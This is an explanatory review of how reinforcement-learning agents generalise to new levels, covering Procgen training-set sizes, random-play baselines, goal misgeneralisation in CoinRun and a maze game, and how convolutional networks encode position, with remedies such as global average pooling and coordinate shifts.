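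OpenAI repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where mazes range from 3 to 25 cells across and the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. The agents in this game had memory. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with the IMPALA network.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
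| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance had nearly gone by 4,000 training levels. In the mazes it was still sizeable at 20,000 and disappeared only at 128,000. One possible reason, from the theory, is that an agent with a memory can use its history to recognise which level it is in. Comparing the two games can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways. The gap also depends on the network. With the smaller NatureCNN, it was still 12 percentage points in CoinRun at 4,000 levels.

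Training on more levels can make an agent better even at the levels it trains on. With NatureCNN in CoinRun, the training score fell from 99% to about 90% as the number of levels grew, presumably because there was more to memorise. But in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with many scattered coins, the average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. OpenAI suggests that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that also work on harder ones.

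*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games of which CoinRun was the first, so that conclusions would not rest on one or two games. Its levels vary in layout, artwork, and the positions and timing of objects. Agents trained on small sets of levels overfitted strongly in almost all 16 games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores again rose with the number of training levels, once there were enough levels.

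That experiment took too much computation to repeat for every new method, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels in the standard "hard" setting, or 200 in the less computationally demanding "easy" one, and testing on the full range of levels. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalise and leaves a lot of room for improvement. Researchers have since used this protocol to compare many remedies, including image augmentation.

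Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to imitate the way researchers trained on Atari. Every episode presented the levels in the same order, and the agent advanced until it failed one. It rarely got past the twentieth. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, and their learning curves looked like steady progress. But when the researchers tested the same agents on levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing useful.

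### Control tasks that need only a few starting points

Some tasks need far fewer levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on simulated control tasks and tested them on 100 new random seeds. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, about 10 training seeds were enough for it to generalise well. In Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, agents overfitted with very few seeds, but with five or more they could hit boxes in new places. Agents also generalised well in Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target point. Zhang and colleagues concluded that deep reinforcement learning generalises well in simulators of this kind once the training data are diverse enough.

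These results are consistent with those from mazes, because a new seed changes much less in Acrobot and Thrower. In Acrobot it changes only the starting position and speed of the pendulum, which soon swings through states the agent reached from other starts during training. In Thrower it moves the box, and a throw that is right for one position is nearly right for a position close by. A new maze changes the correct move in many cells, and a small change to a wall can reverse the best route. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on what differs between them, so the number needed for one task is a poor guide to the number needed for another.

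Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's harder tasks fit this explanation. They added four more boxes to Thrower, and a number in the observation showed which one counted. Agents then overfitted even with 100 seeds. Agents balancing a pole on a cart did not overfit when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly overfitted when they received an image. In another task, the agent uncovered a picture bit by bit and had to name what it showed. Even after training on 10,000 pictures, it did better on the training pictures than on new ones. This gap was larger than for an agent that saw the whole picture, presumably because each picture can appear in many half-covered forms.

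### Comparing trained agents with random play

Most of these studies report the gap in performance between training and held-out levels, but not how well an untrained agent would have done. Justesen and colleagues are an exception, and their results for random play show that training on one Zelda level made agents worse than random play on others. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that every gap should be reported with a "random floor". This is the average return on the same levels of an agent that picks each action with equal probability, and it takes minutes to measure.

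Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games in the easy setting, with six training runs per game. Each run lasted 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million. Each agent then played 100 held-out levels both by sampling, which means choosing actions at random according to the network's probabilities, and by greedy (or argmax) selection, which means always taking the most likely action. These are the average returns on held-out levels for five of the games.

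| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds, the agent scored 5.1 times as much as random play when it sampled actions from the network's probabilities. When the same network always took the most likely action, it scored below random play in all six runs. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action scored higher than sampling, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. The two methods gave nearly the same result in StarPilot, where the networks' probabilities were most concentrated on a single action.

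Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can get stuck. Suppose that in a dead end the network gives a 30% probability to pushing against the wall, 20% to turning back, and less to each other action. An agent that samples from these probabilities will turn back after a few steps. A greedy agent always takes the most probable action, so it pushes against the wall, sees the same screen, and pushes again until time runs out. Even an agent acting at random would eventually move away from the wall.

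A different explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, so the network splits probability between them. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If the network gives each of these 20% and gives 25% to moving down, the total for left is 60%, but a greedy agent moves down because that is the most likely single action. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The greedy agent still scored only 0.47 in Miner, so this splitting is probably not the main cause, although the grouping of actions was only approximate.

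The greedy Miner agent did just as badly on its training levels as on new ones. It scored 1.21 on the training levels, about the same as random play, while the sampled agent scored 7.48. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent should act more randomly when it is unsure which environment it is in, but that uncertainty is a less likely explanation for the benefit of sampling here than incomplete learning. The networks' top choice was probably often wrong even in levels they had practised.

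The gap alone would be a misleading measure of generalisation here. In Miner, the greedy agent does no better than chance on either set of levels, yet its gap is 0.61, smaller than the sampled agent's 1.55.

### A gap that grew with no loss on new levels

In Heist, the player has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem, and gets 10 points for the gem and nothing otherwise. The sampled agents scored 2.88 on held-out levels, so they finished about 29% of them. Random play finished about 32%, a difference within the margin of error. Keshari then trained agents for 25 million steps.

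| Heist, sampled actions | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

With longer training, the gap between the agents' scores on training levels and new levels more than doubled. It grew because they got better at the training levels, while their score on new levels barely moved and was never distinguishable from chance. A growing gap would normally suggest worsening overfitting, but these agents had no general skill for the extra training to erode. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the length of training may not be the only reason for the higher training score.

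Even random play has a gap of 0.39 in this table, although a random agent has learned nothing. With a few hundred episodes on each set, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, and the two sets of levels may also differ slightly in difficulty. A gap of a few tenths of a point in Heist is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

Keshari gives several reasons for caution about these results. The agents were weak, and in CoinRun and BossFight they did clearly worse than Cobbe and colleagues' agents at the same stage of training. The study covers one algorithm and half of the Procgen games. Better-trained networks usually put more probability on a single action, so the choice between sampling and greedy selection may matter less for them. In Heist, however, the held-out score was still at chance level after the longer training.

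### How to read the older tables

Most older Procgen scores probably come from sampled actions. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents. In nine, the test code did not explicitly choose how to select actions, so the program sampled by default. Applying the same rule to training and test levels is fair, and scores from these projects are comparable in that respect, but comparing them with greedy scores from another project can be misleading.

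Six of the eleven also report test scores as a running average during training. This average combines scores from several versions of the policy, so it doesn't measure the performance of any single agent. Small differences between methods may also be unreliable. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist, the difference in held-out score was statistically significant on one random draw of test levels but not on another, even though the trained agents were the same.

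The older tables do contain a reference point, if one knows where to look. Cobbe and colleagues convert each game's return *R* to a common scale:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with the screen blanked out, so a normalised score of 0 matches the performance of a blind agent. This is often a stricter standard than random play, since a blind agent can still learn habits such as running to the right. In Dodgeball, Keshari's agents averaged 1.09 on new levels, above the 0.47 for random play but below the blind agent's 1.5.

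Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, found that an agent choosing at random between moving right and jumping right finished about 62% of CoinRun's levels. OpenAI's agents solved about 67% of new levels after training on 100, so they had learned very little that helped on new levels. Training on 1,000 levels raised this to 85%, a real improvement. Agents can succeed by simply moving right because the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, and this weakness in the design prompted a later experiment that moved the coin elsewhere.

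RandomMazes has no published score for a blind agent, but Procgen includes a maze game with the same range of sizes. A blind agent scores 4 out of 10 in that game's hard setting, which means it solves about 40% of the mazes, presumably the small ones. The games differ in what the agent sees and how long it has, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the 68% success rate after training on 1,000 mazes required no general ability to navigate mazes.

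Keshari read the held-out score for Heist off Cobbe and colleagues' graph for the easy setting. The score ends near 2, below the 3.15 that random play earned in Keshari's tests.

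## Experiments that move objects to see whether agents rely on absolute position

Some researchers have moved a single object in a game, leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether the agent follows the object or goes to its old location. They change only one thing because a low score on held-out levels, which differ from the training levels in many ways, doesn't show which details of the training levels the agent relied on.

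### An extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a version of DQN that is easier to interpret. For each action, the network stores 20 reference patterns, each with a fixed return between −25 and 25. It compares the current screen with these patterns and computes the action's Q-value as the average of their returns, weighted by similarity. A decoder can turn the patterns back into pictures.

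In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The decoded patterns for a return of 25 had yellow blobs in many places, which differed between actions. Annasamy and Sycara interpreted the blobs as remembered positions of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man was at one of the positions stored for "right", the agent would go right and expect a return of 25.

In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers added a pellet right beside a path the agent had taken in training. The agent went past it and repeated its old moves, and the network's weights on its patterns indicated high confidence in those moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. The agents failed even though they were not badly trained. After 10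 million frames, the Ms. Pac-Man agent averaged 6,132 points, against 2,251 for double DQN, a standard improvement on DQN.

This is weak evidence, though. Annasamy and Sycara made the test cases by hand after watching the agent play, and they report no success rates. The decoded pictures were also a poor guide to behaviour. Actions chosen by comparing the screen with the pictures matched the agent's real choices about 31% of the time at best, compared with 11% by chance. Annasamy and Sycara also suspected that the network had not detected the extra pellet at all. If so, the agent overlooked a small object, which is a different fault from memorising where Pac-Man should turn.

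### A coin that is no longer at the end

A larger test used CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels, far more than OpenAI's agents had needed to do well on new ones. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. Testing on ordinary held-out levels could not have revealed this, because their coins are at the right-hand end too.

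In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The coin is often in the way of a player heading right, so an agent can collect it without responding to it. The success rate alone can therefore make an agent seem to have half learned its task. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and lava and from getting stuck less often. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in full view behind it.

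The score of an agent that does go for the coin helps show how much room there was for improvement. Armstrong and colleagues trained such an agent further on levels with moved coins, using a proprietary method that inferred two possible goals from the images and asked a person to choose between them. The agent scored 71.70%. The study comes from Aligned AI, a company promoting the method, but the score suggests that many of these levels are hard to finish even for an agent with the right goal.

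Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than this, even when it had always been at the end of the level during training. So the coin may have influenced what the agents did, but not much.

### A direction, not a place

The CoinRun agent had learned to move right rather than to go to the coin's old position, though these results alone could fit either explanation. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent that had memorised the coin's old place beside the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

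This makes sense because CoinRun's view is centred on the agent. The picture moves with the agent, so the end of the level has no fixed position in it for the agent to memorise.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in sight. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, yet the agent kept going. The actor had come to depend on a direction while the critic depended on a place, even though they shared the same convolutional layers and trained on the same experience. Fixing the critic alone might therefore not fix the behaviour.

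### Cheese away from the corner

In the maze game, by contrast, the picture shows the whole maze in a fixed frame, so the top right corner is always in about the same part of the image. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in that corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere within a square region at the corner, from 1 to 16 cells wide. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

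Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined these networks in more detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The networks trained with the two smallest regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner. For the network trained with the 5-by-5 region, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the path to it split from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. This network had therefore learned both to go to the corner and to go to the cheese, and which it did depended on the maze.

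The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and to the fork. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after allowing for the number of steps along the path. Only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that can't walk through walls, but the network apparently also responded to how close the cheese looked in the picture.

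About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers produced by one filter, and in these 11 the high numbers appear where the cheese is. To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with numbers recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers by hand often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked best near the route to the top right corner, so the old habit was still influencing the mouse.

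An agent can therefore use absolute position without memorising. In every maze, these channels encode the cheese's current position in the picture, which an agent with a fixed view needs in order to find a route. The fault is the agent's other habit of preferring one corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

### How often the object has to move in training

One remedy is to move the object during training too. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and that doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in every training level but only within the rightmost 20% of the level, which was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

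Such small amounts of variation are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a simplified maze game in which the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training levels that had the cheese elsewhere, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary PPO training, the mouse still went to the corner unless the share was around 10%.

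They also explain why the reward does so little to prevent this. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of that value, it may stop at this policy. The theorem proves only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily, and the CoinRun result shows that a share of 2% can be enough to prevent it.

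In a second game, the usual cue was a dish that lay in the same cell as the cheese in most training levels. Moving the cheese off the dish in 1% of levels was enough. Reliance on a fixed location may be harder to train away than reliance on a misleading object, but the two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the effect of position alone, using 122 levels that had the same walls and the same starting cell for the mouse and differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese moved more often could reach it in a larger part of the maze. The cheese positions where agents failed were grouped in regions of the maze.

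Rare levels have more effect if training concentrates on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. If a mouse always goes to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so the training program keeps replaying levels where the cheese is elsewhere. With these methods, moving the cheese in 1% of levels was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. The strongest version worked at every share above zero that they tried, but it relied on a separate algorithm to compute the best possible return for each level. When the program had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training in a third, more complex game.

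Moving the object also removes only one possible misleading cue. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When they then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned to look for an object wherever it was, but it identified the object by colour.

### How a convolutional network can tell where things are

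It is strange that these agents could learn to go to a corner, because their networks are convolutional. A filter that responds to cheese does so anywhere in the image, since its input is a small patch with no information about the patch's position.

Part of the answer is in what happens at the edges. Take a row of seven pixels that all have the value 1, and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours. The pixels at the ends have only one neighbour, so the network puts a zero in the empty place. This is called zero padding, and networks commonly use it to stop the image from shrinking at each layer. Applying the filter three times gives:

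| Layer | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| First | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Second | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| Third | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input was the same everywhere, but after three layers each value shows how far the pixel is from the nearest end. The padding affects values one pixel further inwards with each layer. A filter with unequal weights could also distinguish left from right.

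Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether real networks contain this kind of information. They froze the weights of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, neither of which had been trained to track position. They then trained one small layer to turn the classifiers' internal features into a map that gets steadily brighter from left to right, whatever the image shows. On new photographs, the correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.93 for ResNet and 0.74 for VGG, where 1 is perfect. The same layer working directly on the pixels scored 0.01. On a blank white image, which contains no visual clues, ResNet scored 0.99.

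In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues report that zero padding drives this encoding and that networks without padding do not encode position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) also concluded that convolutional layers can exploit absolute location.

The other part of the answer is how the agent turns the feature maps from the convolutional layers into a single decision. The IMPALA network first flattens the maps, writing all their numbers out as one long list. The list is the input to a dense (fully connected) layer. A number from the top right of a map always lands in the same place in the list and has its own weights, so the dense layer can learn "cheese in the top right means go up" without learning anything about cheese in the bottom left.

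Islam and colleagues found in the follow-up that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task. It would help in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where the agent collects keys in a maze and the keys it already has appear as icons in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons. It responded to keys wherever they appeared in the picture, and would have done better to treat that corner differently.

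### Averaging in place of flattening

If flattening lets the network tie its behaviour to places in the image, one simple remedy is to remove it. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, came to this by accident when a programming mistake shrank the dense layer after the flattening step to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. They then replaced flattening in the IMPALA network with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average value. They call the resulting network Impoola.

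The average of a map is the same wherever its high values are, so averaging a map that responds to fish would show roughly how many fish there are but not where they are. The agent still has to choose which way to swim, so the convolutional layers must detect relative positions, such as a small fish to the right of the player, before the averaging.

Trumpp and colleagues measured this with translation-sensitivity maps. They used Bigfish, a game in which the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. They took a scene with the player near the middle and moved all the fish together, including the player, by up to 8 pixels in each direction while the background stayed still. The relative positions did not change, so the best action should be much the same. For each shift, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the actions:

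sensitivity = Σₐ | π(a | original) − π(a | shifted) |

For example, if a shift changes the probability of "left" from 70% to 40% and of "right" from 30% to 60%, the sensitivity is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The highest possible value is 2. The map shows the sensitivity for every shift, with the unshifted position at the centre.

The IMPALA network's action probabilities changed substantially as the fish moved, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable. Two other versions fell between them. One took the maximum of each feature map instead of the average, and the other averaged each quarter of the map separately, which preserves some information about location. The test covered only one game, chosen because its fish and background are easy to separate.

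After training on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, the largest Impoola network also scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The two designs' scores were much closer on the training levels, which is what one would expect if IMPALA had memorised more.

### Less position or fewer weights

Pooling both removes information about position and makes the dense layer much smaller. These figures are for networks with twice the standard number of filters. The figures for the version that averages quarters follow from the same architecture.

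| Network | Numbers entering the dense layer | Parameters in the dense layer | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA (flattening) | 4,096 | 1,048,832 | 1,441,680 |
| Average of each quarter | 256 | 65,792 | 458,640 |
| Impoola (average of each map) | 64 | 16,640 | 409,488 |

Nearly three quarters of IMPALA's parameters are in the dense layer. The improvement could come from losing information about position, from losing these parameters, or from easier training in general. The 17% figure does not distinguish between these explanations. It also compares networks of different widths, since the largest Impoola had four times the standard number of filters and the largest IMPALA had three times.

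The differences between games are some evidence that position matters. In four Procgen games (CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper and CaveFlyer), the view stays centred on the agent, so a place in the image is already a position relative to the agent. An object in the top right, for example, is above the agent and to its right. Flattening should do less harm in these games and might even help. Trumpp and colleagues found the largest gains from pooling in the games without agent-centred views. In their comparison of designs on ten games, IMPALA had an advantage only in CoinRun and Ninja, mostly early in training. It had none in CaveFlyer, the other agent-centred game in that comparison.

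The version that averages quarters has only 12% more parameters than Impoola, but it keeps information about which quarter of the picture something is in. In games with a fixed view, it did better than IMPALA and worse than Impoola. Because the two pooled networks are nearly the same size, the number of parameters can't easily explain the difference between them. But the quarters version has most of Impoola's reduction in parameters, so its advantage over IMPALA could come from having fewer parameters or from keeping less information about position.

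Trumpp and colleagues also tried pruning, which gradually removed 90% of IMPALA's weights during training, but it brought no improvement, so having fewer weights was not enough by itself. They caution that pruning was designed for methods like DQN and that their training runs were fairly short.

Other results are harder to explain by position. In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and four times as much training, Impoola also finished ahead in the agent-centred games. It did better, too, when agents trained on the full range of levels, where there is no fixed set to memorise. With DQN, it improved scores on both training and new levels. These results suggest that pooling makes the network easier to train. Trumpp and colleagues found a possible reason in the second convolutional layer, where the share of neurons with almost no output rose during training in IMPALA and fell in Impoola.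 SoftMoE, a rival design that also avoids the oversized dense layer but does not average whole maps, gave a smaller but still noticeable improvement.

Impoola therefore probably succeeds partly because it makes agents rely less on absolute position, particularly in games with a fixed view, but how much this contributes is unknown. Trumpp and colleagues tested their agents on ordinary Procgen levels, in which many things change at once. Moving the cheese in a maze would test more directly whether pooling stops an agent from memorising which corner to go to.

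Pooling does not completely remove information about absolute position either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a network that ended in global average pooling to report which cell the picture was in. The network was right 100% of the time, even on a 7-by-7 grid. It had learned to use different channels for different cells, so a channel's average was high only when the picture was in that channel's cell. When the researchers shuffled the order of the channels, accuracy on that grid fell to 21%.

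That network was trained to report position, but ordinary classifiers with pooling are sensitive to position too. Islam and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 100 kinds of object and shifted its test images by up to 8 pixels. Its answer stayed the same after the shift only 70.1% of the time. They then changed the training instead of the architecture, showing the network two differently shifted crops of each image and penalising differences between its internal features for the two. Agreement rose to 85.6%, and accuracy stayed the same.

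## Randomly shifting coordinates, and other ways to remove absolute position

Many agents receive numerical positions instead of images. A robot may get its own coordinates and those of a target, and a game-playing agent may get a list of objects and their screen coordinates. Absolute position is then one of the agent's inputs, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from padding or a dense layer.

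Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on absolute coordinates. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, using object positions read from the console's memory. They then tested the agents on ten of the games with the same offset added to every coordinate. The objects kept their places relative to each other, so the best actions didn't change. An agent with a transformer, a network that compares the objects in a list with each other, lost 50% of its score. An agent with a plain fully connected network lost 44%.

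Other agents received each object's position relative to the player. The shift lowered their performance by about 1% with the transformer and 5% with the plain network. Their inputs were identical with and without the shift, so these small drops come from chance variation between test games.

### Three ways to move things

Researchers use "translation" for several operations with different effects. Suppose an agent on a line steps from 2 to 3 while the goal is at 7. It gets a reward of −0.1 for an ordinary step and +1 for reaching the goal.

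| Operation | Agent | Goal | Distance left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 → 3 | 7 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Add 4 to every observed position | 6 → 7 | 11 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Move agent and goal together by 4 in a stored transition | 6 → 7 | 11 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Move the agent alone by 4 in a stored transition | 6 → 7 | 7 | 0 | +1 |

Adding an offset to every observed position changes only what the agent sees, like moving the origin of a map. The real agent is still at 2. Moving the agent and goal together gives the same numbers here, but it creates a record of a step that never happened. That record is correct only if the same step would have worked four cells further right, as it would on open floor but not if there is a wall. Moving the agent alone also changes its distance from the goal, so the program has to recalculate the reward.

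```
SHIFT THE OBSERVATIONS
at the start of each episode:
    draw a random offset for each axis
at every step:
    add the offset to every position the agent observes
        (agent, goal, walls, other objects)
    let the policy choose an action from the shifted observation

MOVE AGENT AND GOAL TOGETHER
for a stored transition (state, action, reward, next state):
    draw a random offset for each axis
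    add it to the agent's and the goal's position in both states
    if the moved step would hit a wall, draw again
    keep the action and the reward

MOVE THE AGENT ALONE
for a stored transition (state, action, reward, next state):
    draw a random offset for each axis
    add it to the agent's position in both states
    if the moved step would hit a wall, draw again
    recompute the distance to the goal, the reward,
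        and whether the episode has ended
```

The offset must not change velocities, because a velocity depends on the difference between two positions, and (x′ + δ) − (x + δ) = x′ − x. Relative distances also stay the same when everything shifts together. Joint angles should also stay the same, as should a walking robot's height, because a robot raised above the floor would fall.

Both states in a transition need the same offset, or the agent will seem to have jumped. For the same reason, an agent with memory needs one offset for the whole episode.

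Other ways of disturbing numeric inputs do not have this effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), which also shifts images by random amounts, either multiplies a numeric state by a random factor or adds random noise to it. If noise moves an agent from 2 to 2.3 and a goal from 7 to 6.6, the distance between them drops from 5 to 4.3. Training with such noise may make an agent less sensitive to small errors, but it does not teach the agent that location is irrelevant.

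### Why a common shift forces the agent to use the goal

A very simple controller shows how the shift works. An agent moves along a line, and the controller sets its speed *u* from its position *x* and the goal's position *g*:

u = w₁x + w₂g + b

Training can change the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant *b*. The controller should output k(g − x), where *k* is a positive number, so that the agent heads for the goal and slows down as it gets close.

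Suppose the goal is at 7 in every training episode. The controller is then right if

w₁x + 7w₂ + b = 7k − kx

for every *x* the agent visits. It visits many, so w₁ has to be −k. That leaves 7w₂ + b = 7k, which is one equation with two unknowns. It has infinitely many solutions, and these are three of them:

| w₂ | b | Where the agent stops if the goal moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 3 |
| k/2 | 3.5k | 5 |
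| 0 | 7k | 7 |

All three controllers behave identically in training. The last one ignores the goal and has memorised the number 7. In general, the output for a goal at *g* is wrong by (w₂ − k)(g − 7).

The solution that training finds depends on details unrelated to the task. If gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and minimises the squared error, w₂ ends at 98% of its correct value. If we measure in units ten times as large, so that the goal is at 0.7, w₂ ends at only 33%. Many training programs also rescale each input to have an average of zero. A goal that never moves then becomes a constant 0, and w₂ keeps its random initial value.

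Now add a random offset δ to both positions. The distance to the goal is unchanged, so the correct output is too:

w₁(x + δ) + w₂(7 + δ) + b = 7k − kx

This has to hold for every *x* and every δ. We can match the terms on the two sides:

- The terms in *x* give w₁ = −k.
- The terms in δ give w₁ + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = k.
- The remaining terms give 7w₂ + b = 7k, so b = 0.

The controller that memorised 7 now fails during training, because the goal's coordinate is different in every episode. The reward now favours the general controller, which it did not do before. For a linear controller, two different offsets are enough to rule out every solution except the general one.

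A neural network is more flexible, so the guarantee is weaker. If the offsets range from −5 to 5, the network has only seen goals between 2 and 12 and could do anything with a goal at 40. Shifting the agent and goal together also creates no new relative positions. If the agent always starts to the left of the goal, it does so in every shifted copy too, and it may never learn to go left. Moving the agent alone would add starting positions to the right of the goal.

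### Fixed landmarks

A common shift makes the origin useless as a reference point, but the agent may have others. Suppose the controller also receives the position of a wall, with weight w₃. The wall is at 0 before the shift, and the goal is always seven cells from it. Matching terms as before gives w₁ = −k, w₂ + w₃ = k and 7w₂ + b = 7k. The controller can again ignore the goal, with w₂ = 0, w₃ = k and b = 7k. It has then memorised "seven cells from the wall" instead of "at 7". Only moving the goal relative to the wall during training prevents this.

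An experiment by Derstroff and colleagues shows that removing the origin alone can help little. In their game Tag, the agent has to catch a moving target among distractors. They gave the agent all positions relative to one object, the anchor, and varied which object that was.

| Positions relative to | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
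| A distractor | 0.7 |
| The origin (absolute) | 1.8 |

The agent given positions relative to a fixed landmark is as immune to shifts as the one given player-relative positions, because shifting the whole scene changes neither set of positions. But the landmark never moves within the arena, so the agent's inputs are absolute positions minus a constant. It still had to learn separately what to do in each part of the arena, and it barely learned to catch the target. The player-relative version also had the advantage of coordinates rotated to match the direction the player was facing.

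### When the agent needs to know where it is

Sometimes absolute position is an agent's only clue to something it needs to know. Suppose a building has fixed walls that the agent can't observe, and the goal is in a new place in each episode. An agent at 4 with a goal at 7 has to walk around a wall at 5, while an agent at 14 with a goal at 17 can go straight ahead, though the goal is just as far away. Without shifts, the agent can learn where the walls are by bumping into them, and it should memorise their positions.

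Random shifts of the observations would ruin this. With an offset of 5 in one case and −5 in the other, the agent sees itself at 9 and the goal at 12 both times. The inputs are the same but the best actions differ, so a policy without memory can't choose the best action in both cases.

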